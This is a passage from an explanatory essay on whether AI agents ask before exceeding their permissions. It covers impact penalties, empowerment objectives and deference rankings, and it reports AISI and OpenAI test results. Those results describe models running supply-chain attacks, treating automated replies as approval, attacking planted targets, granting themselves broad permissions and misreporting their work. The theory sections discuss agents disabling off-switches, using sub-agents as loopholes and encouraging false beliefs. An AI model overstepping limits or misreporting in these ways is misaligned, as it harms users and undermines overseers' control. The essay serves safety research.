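The assistant could also reach the threshold later, after a mixture of complaints and quiet days. But if the owner does mind, the odds against that hypothesis do not rise on average, so they are unlikely ever to rise very far. If the hypothesis starts at a probability of 5%, the chance that it ever falls below 0.5% is at most 9.5%. This bound is much weaker for a hypothesis that starts close to the threshold. If it starts at 0.6%, three quiet days are enough to bring it below 0.5%, and an owner who minds would stay quiet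 that long 73% of the time.

These figures are for the case where she notices every borrowing. If she doesn't, her silence isn't evidence of what she prefers, but the assistant may still read it as consent.

A working system may drop the hypothesis altogether. REVOIR keeps only five hypotheses at a time on the question-answering task, and its language model can discard old ones as the conversation continues. An objection with a probability of 1% might never be among the five. The model can still add it later, but may be unlikely to unless the user mentions something related.

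The owner may not notice when the assistant loses its last doubt about the rack. It still asks her about deadlines, file formats and which project she meant, because its hypotheses still differ on those. She could easily assume from these questions that it would also ask about the rack.

Bengio and colleagues suggest a way to give small doubts more weight. They imagine a committee whose members hold different hypotheses, one of which is right. If the committee averages its members' forecasts of harm, the others may outvote the member who is right. It would be safer to use the most pessimistic forecast, with some allowance for how plausible each hypothesis is. Their method finds the hypothesis with the highest product of probability and predicted chance of harm, and uses its forecast to decide whether to block an action. Given enough independent data, the true chance of harm won't exceed this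 forecast, as long as the true hypothesis started with a positive probability.

Suppose one hypothesis has a probability of 1% and predicts certain harm, while another has a probability of 99% and predicts a 0.5% chance of harm. The average forecast is about 1.5%, which a designer might accept. Multiplying each hypothesis's probability by its forecast gives 0.01 and 0.00495. The method uses the forecast from the hypothesis with the larger product, which is certain harm, so it blocks the action. If the first hypothesis's probability falls to 0.4%, its product is only 0.004. The method then uses the other hypothesis's forecast of 0.5% and may allow the action.

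If an outcome is bad under every value hypothesis an agent considers, no evidence will convince the agent that it isn't. A commenter on Christiano's post suggests making the agent certain that human extinction would be astronomically bad, but uncertain about exactly how bad and about most other things people want. The agent would then have no reason to ask whether extinction is bad. The commenter admits that it is tricky to define who counts as human in the long term. If the designers got that definition wrong, the agent would be certain of the wrong definition too.

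## Building a cost on power into the agent's values

An agent may never learn that people object to losing control, or it may learn this and later dismiss it as too unlikely to matter. Designers who don't want to rely on what the agent learns can write a cost on power into its values. Where they put that cost determines whether the agent asks before taking power or avoids taking it.

### One cost, several places to put it

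Suppose again that the server rack adds 20 to whichever project the owner wants, and that leaving it alone scores 0. The table shows five ways to penalize the assistant for taking the rack. Asking carries no penalty here, and the last row assumes a 75% chance that the owner approves.

| Cost of taking the rack | Best result without asking | Result with the owner's answer | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
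| None | 20 (takes it) | 20 | 0 |
| 6 under every hypothesis | 14 (takes it) | 14 | 0 |
| 25 under every hypothesis | 0 (leaves it) | 0 | 0 |
| 60 under one hypothesis with a probability of 10%, otherwise none | 14 (takes it) | 18 | 4 |
| 25 under every hypothesis, waived if the owner approves | 0 (leaves it) | 15 | 15 |

A certain cost of 6 and a 10% chance of a cost of 60 are equal on average, but only the uncertain cost gives the assistant a reason to ask. A certain cost of 25 stops it from taking the rack but gives it no more reason to ask than it had with no cost. In the last row, the assistant asks even though all its hypotheses agree, because the owner's permission removes the cost.

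Even when the assistant knows the cost for certain, whether it should take the rack can depend on which project the owner wants, if the projects benefit by different amounts. Suppose the rack would add 30 to the forecasts, 20 to the enzymes and only 5 to the film, and taking it costs 15. If the owner wants the film, taking the rack loses 10, so the assistant should leave it alone. With its usual probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a perfect answer is worth 20% of 10, or 2. But the assistant can get all of that by asking which project she wants, without mentioning the rack.

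### Attainable utility preservation

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) consider a designer who gives an agent a reward function, sees the agent misbehave and corrects the function. The correction comes too late if the agent has already broken factory equipment, for example. They therefore want the agent to preserve its ability to pursue whichever reward function the designer eventually settles on. Nobody knows that function in advance, so they substitute a set of auxiliary, possibly random, reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$.

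Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), replaces the original reward $R$ with

$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Here $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward that the agent could collect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then acted optimally for $R_i$, and $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. The fraction measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, and $\lambda$ scales the penalty for that change.

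Suppose an agent in a small grid gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. After that, the agent can't collect any auxiliary reward, so the fraction equals 1 and reaching the goal gives a net reward of $1-\lambda$. With the default $\lambda$ of 0.67, the net reward is 0.33, so the agent goes to the goal. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the net reward is negative and the agent never finishes the task.

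Turner and colleagues write that $\lambda$ loosely expresses the designer's beliefs about how badly $R$ might be misspecified. The designer's doubt thus becomes a fixed penalty in a single reward function, and the agent has nothing left to learn about that function. Because the penalty is the same whatever people really want, the agent has no reason to ask them, whether it accepts the penalty or forgoes the power.

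The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, so it penalizes the agent for gaining power. If it covered only losses, an agent that expected people to shut it down could prevent the shutdown without penalty, because staying on would increase its ability to pursue the auxiliary goals.

Even so, the basic formula hardly discourages an agent from disabling its off-switch. Suppose the switch will end the episode unless the agent disables it within two steps, and the only auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on. With a discount rate of 0.996, disabling the switch at once is worth 250. Doing nothing is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch a step later. The penalty is therefore 1/249 of $\lambda$. The researchers solve this by imagining that the agent does nothing for several more steps after either choice. If it has disabled the switch,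 it is still on and can expect another 250, but otherwise it is off and can expect nothing.

### What to compare the action with

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues tested several versions of the penalty in five small grid worlds. An agent could fail by pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the off-switch, putting a rescued vase back in danger, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person. They also tested relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018. This method penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach, but not for making them easier.

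| Agent | What it compares its action with | What it pays for | Tests it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Doing nothing from this step on | Gains and losses | None |
| AUP, starting state | The state at the start | Gains and losses | Off-switch, pallet |
| AUP, inaction | Never having acted | Gains and losses | Vase |
| AUP, losses only | Doing nothing from this step on | Losses | Off-switch |
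| Relative reachability | Never having acted | Losses | Off-switch, vase |
| No penalty | – | – | Crate, person, off-switch |

A poor choice of comparison can create a new problem. In the vase example, the agent earns its reward by lifting the vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an agent that uses inaction as its comparison is penalized for as long as the vase is whole. After collecting the reward, it puts the vase back on the belt so that the vase breaks and the penalty ends. An agent that compares everything with the starting state has the opposite fault. It stops the pallet, whose movement has nothing to do with the agent, because that movement would change the world.

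Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used the same comparison as full AUP and penalized gains as well as losses. The choice of comparison therefore seems to matter more than the choice between counting states and counting rewards. The auxiliary functions mattered surprisingly little, and although the researchers drew 30 at random by default, five were enough.

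Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, 2020) then tested AUP in SafeLife, a game based on John Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of living cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned rewards for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green patterns that its reward ignored. They used a single auxiliary function, produced by a neural network trained on what the agent saw while moving at random. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

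| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |

A simpler penalty on any change from the starting state led to fewer side effects in some of the static worlds, but with it the agent usually earned no reward where cells appeared at random. AUP was also sensitive to the weight on its penalty, $\lambda$. At a final $\lambda$ of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

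*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting $\lambda$ while the agent is running, using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques for keeping error rates within a chosen limit. The resulting guarantee covers the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, which is useful for mistakes that a company can survive and count, such as broken vases. It offers less protection against an agent that takes control permanently, because a single failure could leave no chance to correct it.

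### Power that the penalty overlooks

The trouble with the off-switch also affects the server rack, and looking further ahead doesn't solve it. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 per step on the present machines and 3 per step with the rack, and the discount rate is again 0.996. Under this goal, taking the rack now is worth 750 (ignoring the step it takes to set up), while doing nothing now and taking it at the next step is worth $1 + 0.996 \times 750 = 748$. The penalty is only 2/748 of $\lambda$, although the rack triples the reward the assistant can get at each step.

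In the off-switch case, several steps of inaction removed the opportunity, so the comparison showed a large difference. The rack will still be there after nine idle steps, so a penalty on changes in what the agent could achieve barely penalizes taking power that was always within its reach. If the designers instead compared the assistant with a version that could never take the rack, taking it would count as tripling the assistant's ability, and the penalty would be $2\lambda$. To make that comparison, they would need to know in advance which opportunities to rule out.

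Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has described another loophole, which uses sub-agents. The assistant could write a second program and give it control of the rack. This program would work on the owner's project and block the assistant from using the rack for anything else. The penalty depends on what the assistant could achieve if it switched to an auxiliary goal. The second program wouldn't help with that, so the assistant's measured ability would stay about the same. Yet the owner would have lost the rack, and the project would have all of its extra computing power.

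Designers could count the second program's abilities as the assistant's own, but they would then have to define a sub-agent. A copy of the assistant clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether an outside contractor or a colleague the assistant has persuaded to help does.

AUP can also get in the way when the owner wants the assistant to gather resources for her. If she tells it to raise money, AUP would penalize it for keeping the money in a fund it controls, because the fund would increase its ability to pursue almost any auxiliary goal. The penalty gives it a reason to put the money in an account that only she can use. But if the assistant needs to spend the money itself, she has to lower $\lambda$ or exempt the fund. An exemption that depends on her approval gives the assistant a reason to ask, as in the last row of the first table, but also to present the request in whatever way makes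 her most likely to say yes.

Turner acknowledges that his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, doesn't present a method that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power. It presents attainable utility preservation (AUP) as a way to reduce an agent's impact.

### Rewarding the human's power

Designers can also measure what people are able to do, and reward the agent for preserving or increasing it. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined an agent's empowerment as the largest amount of information that its actions can carry about the future state of the world:

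$$E = \max_{\pi}\, I_{\pi}(A; S').$$

$A$ is the agent's action, $S'$ is the state that follows, $\pi$ is a way of choosing actions, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures in bits how much you can learn about one quantity from another. Someone who can reliably walk into any of four rooms has 2 bits of empowerment, and she has none if somebody locks her in the hall.

An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment doesn't need to know what she wants, because it can give her more options without guessing which she will choose. But empowerment is hard to compute, so researchers use approximations. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes two. Du and colleagues (2020) measured how widely the final states vary when actions are random, and Myers and colleagues (2024) trained a system to represent states in a way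 that lets it estimate empowerment.

An approximation of empowerment can rank situations differently from empowerment itself. Suppose one person can end up at position 0 or 10 on a line, and another can end up at 4, 5, 6 or 7. If each position is equally likely under random actions, the variance in position is 25 for the first person and 1.25 for the second. But the first has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has 2. An assistant that maximised variance would give someone two distant options instead of four close ones.

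These designs build a penalty for disempowering the user into the assistant's only objective, so it avoids blocking her whatever her goals are. It has no hypotheses about those goals, and nothing she could tell it about them would change its score. For example, it might move her furniture out of every doorway without asking whether she wanted it there.

### Counting the goals that people can reach

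Heitzig and Potham's measure deals with people more explicitly. For each goal $g$ that a person $h$ might have, their robot estimates the probability $V_h(s,g)$ that she would achieve it from state $s$ if she wanted to. It takes into account her mistakes, her habits, what she expects other people to do, and what the robot itself plans to do. Her power in bits is

$$W_h(s) = \log_2 X_h(s), \qquad X_h(s) = \sum_g V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

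The experiment uses $\zeta = 2$, which favours reliable options. If a person can choose either of two outcomes and be certain of getting it, $X_h = 2$, or 1 bit. If she can instead choose between two coin tosses, there are four possible outcomes, and she can get each with probability one half by picking the right toss, so $X_h = 4 \times (\tfrac12)^2 = 1$, or 0 bits.

The robot's reward at each moment is

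$$U_r(s) = -\Big(\sum_h X_h(s)^{-1}\Big)^{\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is slightly above 1 to discourage the robot from giving people much more power at one time than another. The formula protects people who have little power. Taking away someone's last choice between two options raises her term in the sum from 1/2 to 1. Another person who already has at least two options contributes no more than 1/2, so no increase in that person's power can make up for the loss.

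The robot doesn't know anyone's actual goals or form beliefs about them, so the cost of disempowering people is fixed, as it is in AUP. The robot still has a reason to ask people questions. Suppose a person orders the robot to do A or B, makes a mistake in 10% of her replies, and discounts a result by 1% for each step of delay. If her confirmations don't match her order, she starts again. Without any confirmation, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.900. One confirmation raises it to 0.984, two raise it to 0.988, and three lower it to 0.980, so the robot asks for two confirmations before obeying.

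The robot asks because mistakes reduce the person's ability to reach her goals, whatever they are. Asking helps only if she understands the question. Suppose the robot can do A or B for her. If it picks one itself, $X_h = 1$. If it offers her two labelled buttons and commits to doing what the labels say, $X_h = 2$, provided she makes no mistakes. If the buttons have no labels, she can only guess, and $X_h = 2 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac12$. So the robot would rather choose for her than offer her a choice she can't understand.

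To test the design, Heitzig and Potham put a robot and a simulated person in a small grid with a locked door between the person and her goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way without being told where she wanted to go. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour in a simple case. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the design, and for studies in large environments with real people.

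### Power that the robot keeps

A robot with this objective can still become more powerful than the people it serves. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, it opens a series of boxes containing switches, each of which controls some feature of the world. The person can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The robot gives her those and moves on to the next box, because explaining or delivering the others would delay the next increase in her power. It never has a reason to ask whether it should keep the others. If each box has ten switches and she can use four, after five boxes she has 20 and the robot has 30.

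The robot might also remove an off-switch. In another example, a person can reach 100 goals with the robot's help, and the robot decides whether to enable a pause button and a destroy button. It expects her to press each enabled button 1% of the time. It usually enables only the pause button, because destroying the robot would permanently end its help. If she could reach only about one goal without the robot, it disables both buttons. If it expected her to press the destroy button just 0.1% of the time, it would enable both once she could reach about 92 goals alone. A robot that overestimates how much people need it could therefore disable their pause button, believing this would benefit them.

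The measure counts what a person can achieve given what the robot plans to do, so resources held by an obedient robot count as part of that person's power. This addresses the complaint that a cost on power would stop an agent from gathering resources for its owner. But it means the assistant could keep the rack indefinitely and count it as part of its owner's power, as long as it expected to follow her instructions.

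Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume a small probability that it will later start acting at random, or even try to minimise people's power. Suppose the owner can reach 10 goals if a working assistant runs the rack, 8 if she runs it herself, and 1 if the assistant runs it and fails. If the assistant maximised the average number of goals, it would return the rack only if it estimated its chance of failure at more than about 22%. With their formula (setting $\eta$ to 1 for simplicity), it returns the rack if that chance is above about 2.8%, because the formula gives heavy weight to losing the last few options. The protection still depends on a realistic estimate of the chance of failure, which designers would probably have to supply.

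Sub-agents are less of a problem here than they are for AUP. If a second program takes the rack and won't obey the owner, her power falls no matter which program has the rack. But the measure doesn't rule out deception. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, if two people have correct beliefs about each other, the first is sure to reach her goal and the second has a one-in-three chance. If each wrongly expects the other to be uncooperative, both have a 75% chance. The first person does worse, but the robot's measure of their combined power is higher, so the robot has a reason to encourage both mistakes.

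### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that increases its user's options may reduce other people's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes. The user and the bystander each try to reach a goal square, and a new goal appears whenever one of them succeeds. The assistant learns to maximise a version of the user's empowerment and gives no weight to the bystander's.

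The study compares the bystander's empowerment over a whole episode with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that moves at random. The trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated worlds, depending on the experimental condition. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even when the layout stayed the same. A more capable assistant didn't always do more harm, which suggests that a better objective could let it help the user with less damage to others.

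Yang and colleagues also prove that, under one condition, the bystander is certain to end up with less empowerment. Some of the assistant's actions help the user and hurt the bystander, compared with the reference assistant. If the trained assistant chooses these actions often enough, the bystander loses more from them than it gains from the assistant's other actions.

Penalties based on reachable states could miss this kind of harm. A bystander may still end up in any room he could have reached before, but only because the assistant opens and closes the doors, so his own actions no longer determine where he goes. Yang and colleagues' measure captures that loss because it tracks the connection between his actions and their results.

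Suppose the owner of the rack has a colleague who also uses it. The assistant can share the rack, giving each of them two possible jobs, or reserve it, giving the owner four and the colleague one. An assistant that maximises the owner's empowerment will reserve the rack, because that raises hers from 1 bit to 2. Heitzig and Potham's formula ranks sharing higher because it gives a lower sum of the inverses of each person's number of possible jobs, which is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 with sharing and 1/4 + 1 = 1.25 without. Using the formula this way requires the assistant to include everyone its actions might affect and to have a reasonable model of what each of them can do.

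An assistant that counts only the owner's power also has nothing to gain from asking the colleague. Asking the owner might not help him either, because she may be happy to have the rack to herself.

### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi takes a more direct approach and rewards the agent for waiting for approval. Its utility has five parts, which the paper calls heads:

1. deference, worth +1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off
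2. preserving people's access to the off-switch
3. truthfulness, worth +1 if everything it says is true and −1 otherwise
4. low impact, measured by a version of AUP for agents that can't see the whole state of the world
5. the task, worth between $-B$ and $B$

The agent maximises $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$, with weights that decrease down the list and satisfy

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5,$$

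where $|c_{\min}|$ is the smallest impact penalty above zero.

Suppose $B$ and $|c_{\min}|$ are both 1, and the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. An agent that acts without approval loses $2 \times 7 = 14$ on deference. It could gain at most 8 for truthfulness, 3 for low impact and 2 for the task, a total of 13, so it always waits for approval. Nayebi proves this for a single round of the partially observable off-switch game, and also proves that an agent following the best policy leaves the switch working, never lies and has the least possible impact.

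The agent asks every time, even though the penalty for acting alone is the same under every hypothesis about the task. It would ask before taking the server rack even if it were certain that the owner wanted it to and that it would learn nothing from her answer. The design therefore doesn't require the agent to stay uncertain. But the agent also asks about everything else, and people who have to approve every action may stop reading the requests. Ranking low impact above the task also makes it awkward for the owner to have the agent buy hardware for her, since even the smallest impact penalty outweighs the entire value of the task.

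Another theorem covers a system that has learned the heads imperfectly. Suppose the weights are those above, the learned utility is never off by more than 0.01, and the agent's policy falls at most 0.01 short of the best one. By Nayebi's bound, the chance of an unapproved action, a lie or an avoidable impact is then at most about 12%. For a system that makes thousands of decisions, designers would need much smaller errors or much wider gaps between the weights.

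Over many rounds, future rewards can outweigh the present loss from acting alone. Let $S$ be the sum of the weights, counting the task's weight $B$ times. Later rounds could change the total by up to $2S\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount rate, and the proof requires each head's safety margin to be larger than this. Nayebi gives 1/3 as the limit on $\gamma$ in the most favourable case, and suggests clipping rewards for agents with a higher $\gamma$. The ranking makes the limit stricter, because the margin for low impact can't exceed $\alpha_4$, which is less than a quarter of $S$ since three larger weights come before it. The proof therefore needs $\gamma$ to be below 1/9. At that rate, a reward two steps away counts for less than 1/81 of its value, which is too steep a discount for an agent that has to plan a week of work.

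Nayebi also addresses gradual loss of control. A "control meter" rises with each risky action, and a corrigible agent is not allowed to choose an action that raises it more than doing nothing would. This could catch an assistant that gains control of the company's computers in small steps. But the designers have to set how much each action moves the meter, and they may not recognise an early step as part of gaining control.

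Sub-agents are safe only because Nayebi requires every program the agent creates to inherit the same five heads. If somebody tampers with a sub-agent, no general procedure can decide whether it will ever violate the requirements, although its behavior can still be checked over a limited number of steps.

Waiting for approval protects people only if they use their power to refuse. Nayebi illustrates this with an action that is worth −2 to the human, while switching the agent off is worth −1. The agent waits, tells the truth and leaves the off switch alone, but the human approves every request, so she gets −2 each time.

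## Whether current AI agents ask before exceeding their permissions

The owner's assistant in the example has value hypotheses only by assumption. Most AI agents now in use are language models, trained on large amounts of text and then rewarded for doing tasks well. Nobody has demonstrated that they assign explicit probabilities to utility functions. An agent that exceeds its permissions without asking may have worked out that no answer would change its decision, but it may also have learned that finishing tasks earns rewards, misread its instructions, or been too sure of what the user wanted.

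### Agents that weigh their questions

A few experimental agents do calculate how much an answer would help. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds this calculation to ordinary language models without retraining them. The model gets a list of things the user might want and assigns a probability to each. It then simulates the user's replies to estimate how much each question would improve its decision, as the clarifying assistant REVOIR does. It subtracts a fixed amount for the user's effort and asks the question with the highest positive result. If no result is positive, it acts without asking.

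The researchers tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on three kinds of task. In a guessing game, the agent scored 1 for identifying one of 100 animals, or 10 for identifying one of 15 diseases from a real doctor-patient conversation. In the second task, it predicted which of three flights a traveller would prefer. In the third, it shopped online from a request with some details removed.

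The two scores in the guessing game make the agent consider the stakes. An answer that raises the agent's chance of being right from 50% to 60% is worth 0.1 points for an animal and 1 point for a disease. If the penalty for asking is between those figures, the agent asks only about the disease. An agent that asks whenever its confidence falls below some threshold would treat both cases the same.

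Dong and colleagues compared their method with four alternatives: never asking, always asking a set number of questions, telling the model to ask when it needed to, and using a confidence threshold. Their method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings. Telling the model to ask when needed gave inconsistent and generally worse results. The table shows Gemini's average scores on the guessing game after subtracting the charges.

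| Charge per question | Weighing each question | Best alternative | What the best alternative did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Always asked five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Asked until 50% confident |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Never asked |

In the last row, the agent would have done better by never asking, so it must have overestimated the value of the answers. Its estimates depend on the model's own probabilities, which were reasonably accurate for animals but less accurate for diseases.

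These agents ask what the user wants, not whether they may do something. The researchers supply the list of possible goals and the scores. If we gave such an agent the server-rack problem with the original three projects, it would calculate that asking permission had no value and take the rack. We could read the calculation, so we could say with confidence why it hadn't asked.

The assistant in *AssistanceZero* also tracks probabilities over more than $10^{400}$ possible Minecraft structures. A neural network estimates which block type belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses both predictions to plan. The assistant can move, place blocks, break blocks or do nothing, but it can't send messages. It learns from watching the person and from corrections. When it built some walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others.

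When working with a simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the structure and reduced the person's own building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert reduced them only to 241. People who tried both rated the first assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average and the second's at 1.7, while a human expert got 4.0.

Some of the assistant's work suits nearly any goal. For example, it needs to know very little about the finished house to dig the foundation, but a lot to add the final decorations. An assistant that digs before it knows what the house will look like behaves as the claim about power predicts, though here the result is harmless and easy for the person to undo.

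The researchers first tried a standard learning algorithm, which produced an assistant that built almost nothing. They think it had learned from noisy rewards that placing or breaking a block was usually a mistake, though an observer might have mistaken its inaction for caution. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions worked slightly better, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

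### Asking permission and going ahead anyway

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in September 2026. AISI gave it very hard simulated cybersecurity challenges in which somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, so Astra couldn't reach any real system. AISI also switched off the filters that normally block such activity.

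Astra left the challenge and completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Such an attack puts malicious code into software that other people rely on. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed one in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 completed none.

Astra attacked more often than either of the two older models, although it often asked for permission first and they never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra asked 81% of the time and went ahead after only automated replies 27% of the time, but doesn't make clear which runs these percentages are based on.

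An automated reply is the same whether or not the user objects, so it tells the agent nothing about what the user wants. If attacking was the best choice after the reply, it was also the best choice before the agent asked. An agent that weighs answers could still have asked in case a person replied, intending to go ahead if nobody did. Or Astra may have learned to ask before a drastic step without learning that it needs a real answer. The percentages are consistent with both explanations.

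According to the AISI findings in OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, when its instructions didn't specify whether internet access was allowed. That fell to 2 of 500, or 0.4%, when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly. (Help Net Security doesn't explain why AISI's later figure of 29.2% is so much higher than 12%.) A clear "no" at the start would therefore have prevented most of these attacks, which counts against the idea that Astra had decided to attack regardless of what the user wanted. A real answer to its question could also have been valuable, although a refusal halfway through a task might have less effect than a rule at the beginning.

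Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and AISI regards this as the main limitation of the results. A model that suspects a simulation has less reason to ask, even if it wants to avoid harming people. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that its targets are real, it will treat a loss of 1,000 as an expected loss of 100.

Models have also taken such actions outside simulations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an earlier test in which agents had access to the open internet and some safety filters were off. In 122 attempts at two challenges between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it directed at real people and organisations, according to figures from its technical paper that software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 approached the maintainer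 of an open-source project as part of a planned supply-chain attack. The agents' efforts failed, and AISI knows of no real harm. It is unclear how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

### Telling a model when to ask

OpenAI tested how much a written rule changes its models' behavior. It placed the models in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, where each task could be done safely. It then gave them a confirmation policy, which lists when an agent must stop and get the user's approval, such as before making purchases or sending certain messages. The table shows how often things went wrong with and without the policy.

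| Model | Any unintended outcome, without policy | With policy | Unauthorised transactions, without policy | With policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy contains no information about what a particular user is trying to achieve, yet it prevented about four fifths of Sol's unauthorised transactions. Sol therefore can't have made all of those transactions because of a fixed judgement that approval was unnecessary. Astra's rates were already low, and the policy barely changed its overall rate.

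An agent that stays within its limits in one test may exceed them in another. OpenAI also gave the models extremely hard security problems and planted an easier target that was outside the assignment. Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, although it had attacked outside targets in AISI's simulations. OpenAI warns that this result doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

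In another test, OpenAI took 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks and simulated how each model would have continued them. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, meaning something that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one of Astra's cases, the user wanted a helper that would run every hour to look for failing code checks and fix them. Astra gave the helper broader permissions than the job required, without asking first. This resembles the server rack case, since the extra access might have been useful and the user had no chance to refuse it.

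OpenAI thinks most misbehaviour in coding happens because models are too eager to finish the task and read instructions too permissively, assuming an action is allowed unless it is clearly forbidden. OpenAI bases this on the models' written reasoning, which may not fully record why they acted. Still, the explanation fits the sharp fall in attacks when AISI made its instructions more explicit.

### The model that OpenAI withheld

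In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Astra's planned successor, partly because the model didn't check with users often enough. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a project without asking the user's permission, relied on outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Both articles draw on a Wall Street Journal report, and neither describes the tests or reports how often these behaviours occurred.

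Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was also less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. This improvement may be connected to how well the model stayed within its permissions. Jain said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope.

Training could produce this trade-off without the model considering what different users might want. Suppose a training task gives a score of 1 for a finished project and 0 for an unfinished one, and nobody is there to answer questions. Stopping to ask takes time and never helps, so a model that doesn't ask will score at least as well on every task. It may then keep this habit when a real user could have answered. OpenAI was still looking for the cause when it cancelled the release, so this is only one possibility.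 Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company plans to use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour.

Extra rewards for asking might solve the practical problem, but they wouldn't give the model hypotheses about values. A model could learn to ask before every purchase and still take over a server without asking if its training never included servers.

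### An experiment to separate the explanations

To find out whether an agent weighs the answers it might get, an experimenter would have to vary how much is at stake and whether the act would serve some of the user's likely goals but not others. AISI and OpenAI mainly varied the instructions, which tests something different.

The server-rack task can be set up in two ways. The owner's note is equally unclear in both, so the agent should assign a 50% probability to her wanting the forecasts, 30% to the enzymes and 20% to the film. In the first version, the rack adds 20 to whichever project she wants. In the second, it adds 20 to the forecasts or the enzymes, but the film's only copy is on the rack, and taking over the rack would cause a loss of $L$.

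In the first version, no answer would change the decision to take the rack. In the second, with $L$ at 60, taking the rack is still the best choice for an agent that can't ask, with an expected utility of 4 (80% of 20 minus 20% of 60). A perfect answer would raise that by 12, because the agent would avoid the 20% chance of losing 60. If the delay from asking lowers utility by 5, an agent that weighs answers should ask in the second version whenever $L$ is above 25, and never in the first.

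The experimenter should count how often the agent waits for an answer before taking the rack, whatever it asks. In the second version, "Which project did you mean?" would work as well as a request for permission. The table shows how three kinds of agent should respond to changes in the task.

| Change to the task | Weighs each answer | Asks when unsure of the goal | Asks only when a rule requires it |
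|---|---|---|---|
| The rack would now harm the film | Waits more often | No change | No change |
| The harm to the film grows | Waits more often | No change | No change |
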